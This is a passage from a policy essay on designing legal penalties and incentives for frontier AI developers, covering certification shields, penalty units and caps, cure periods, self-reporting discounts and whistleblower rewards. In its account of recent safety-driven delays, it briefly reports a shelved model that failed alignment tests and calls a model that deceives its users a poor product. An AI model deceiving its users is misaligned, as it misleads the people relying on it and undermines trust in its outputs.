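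Shielding certified developers from lawsuits over misuse could be worthwhile if the certifiers were strict, since these lawsuits are hard to win anyway and the public would give up little. But developers would choose their certifier, so certifiers would have a reason to compete by being lenient, and the government might find this out only after a disaster. A certified developer would also have no legal reason to do more than the standard required. For example, it would lose the incentive that liability provides to spend $1 million on a precaution outside the standard that would prevent $5 million in harm from misuse. A narrower shield that covered fixed and punitive damages but not compensation would keep some of the incentive to exceed the standard and still reward certification.

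### What developers already do without large penalties

In the fall of 2026, two leading developers held back models or training, citing safety. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

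Fixed penalties cannot explain these decisions. A company worth more than a trillion dollars would not delay its next model by six weeks to avoid a $1 million fine. Executives may believe what they say about the dangers, and they also have customers, employees and regulators to consider. A model that deceives its users is a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. Ordinary liability for injuries may also have played a part. The OpenAI case is good evidence that a test can change a release decision, which is one of the assumptions behind damages for skipped tests.

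Developers may still need a further incentive. Both companies set their own standards and could relax them when a competitor moved ahead. The decisions also aren't evidence about developers that ran fewer tests and had no bad results to announce. A year earlier, Trout cited a growing number of reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

The delays may also have achieved little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. No developer has yet faced a large legal penalty for breaching a safety procedure, so it is unknown whether a penalty would have led to a longer delay.

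### Choosing the unit, the cap and the enforcer

A legislature that still wanted fixed sums for frontier safety could avoid some of the faults of the TCPA and BIPA. The most sensible approach is to count one violation for each required step, such as a test, that a developer fails to complete for a particular model. A smaller daily charge should apply for as long as the developer keeps using the model without completing the step, so that a developer that discovers its mistake late still has a reason to stop. The number of users should not affect the sum.

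A cap protects developers from ruin, but it has to rise with the company's revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A cap of 3% without the €15 million alternative would be $1.5 billion for a developer with revenue of $50 billion, and $15 million for one at SB 53's threshold of $500 million. If the state caught one breach in four, the smaller developer would expect to pay $3.75 million for skipping the $4 million test, so it would skip the test. The cap would have to be a little higher for small developers, or the state would have to catch more of their breaches.

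A cure period, which lets a company fix a violation without paying, suits a late report or an incomplete web page but not a test that must come before release. With 30 days to cure, a developer could release the model first and run the test only if someone complained. By then an attacker might have used the model, and a developer that had published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) could not take them back.

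Reducing penalties for developers that report their own violations is easier here than for a chatbot's thousands of failures. In the skipped-test example, the full penalty is $40 million and the chance of detection is one in four, so a developer that stays silent would pay $10 million on average. If the penalty were reduced to $9 million for prompt self-reporting, reporting would be cheaper than staying silent, and skipping the test would still cost more than twice as much as running it.

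Public enforcement suits skipped procedures better than private class actions do, because skipping a procedure endangers everyone without injuring anyone in particular. Anyone who was injured could still sue for their actual losses. The main weakness of public enforcement is that an attorney general may not find out about a breach. A state could pay part of the penalty to an employee who reported one, as the federal government does with people who expose fraud against it. If the employee's share were 15% of a $40 million penalty, an engineer who could prove that the developer had skipped the test would receive $6 million. Such a reward might prompt some false or exaggerated reports, but the attorney general could reject those before the developer had to answer them in court.
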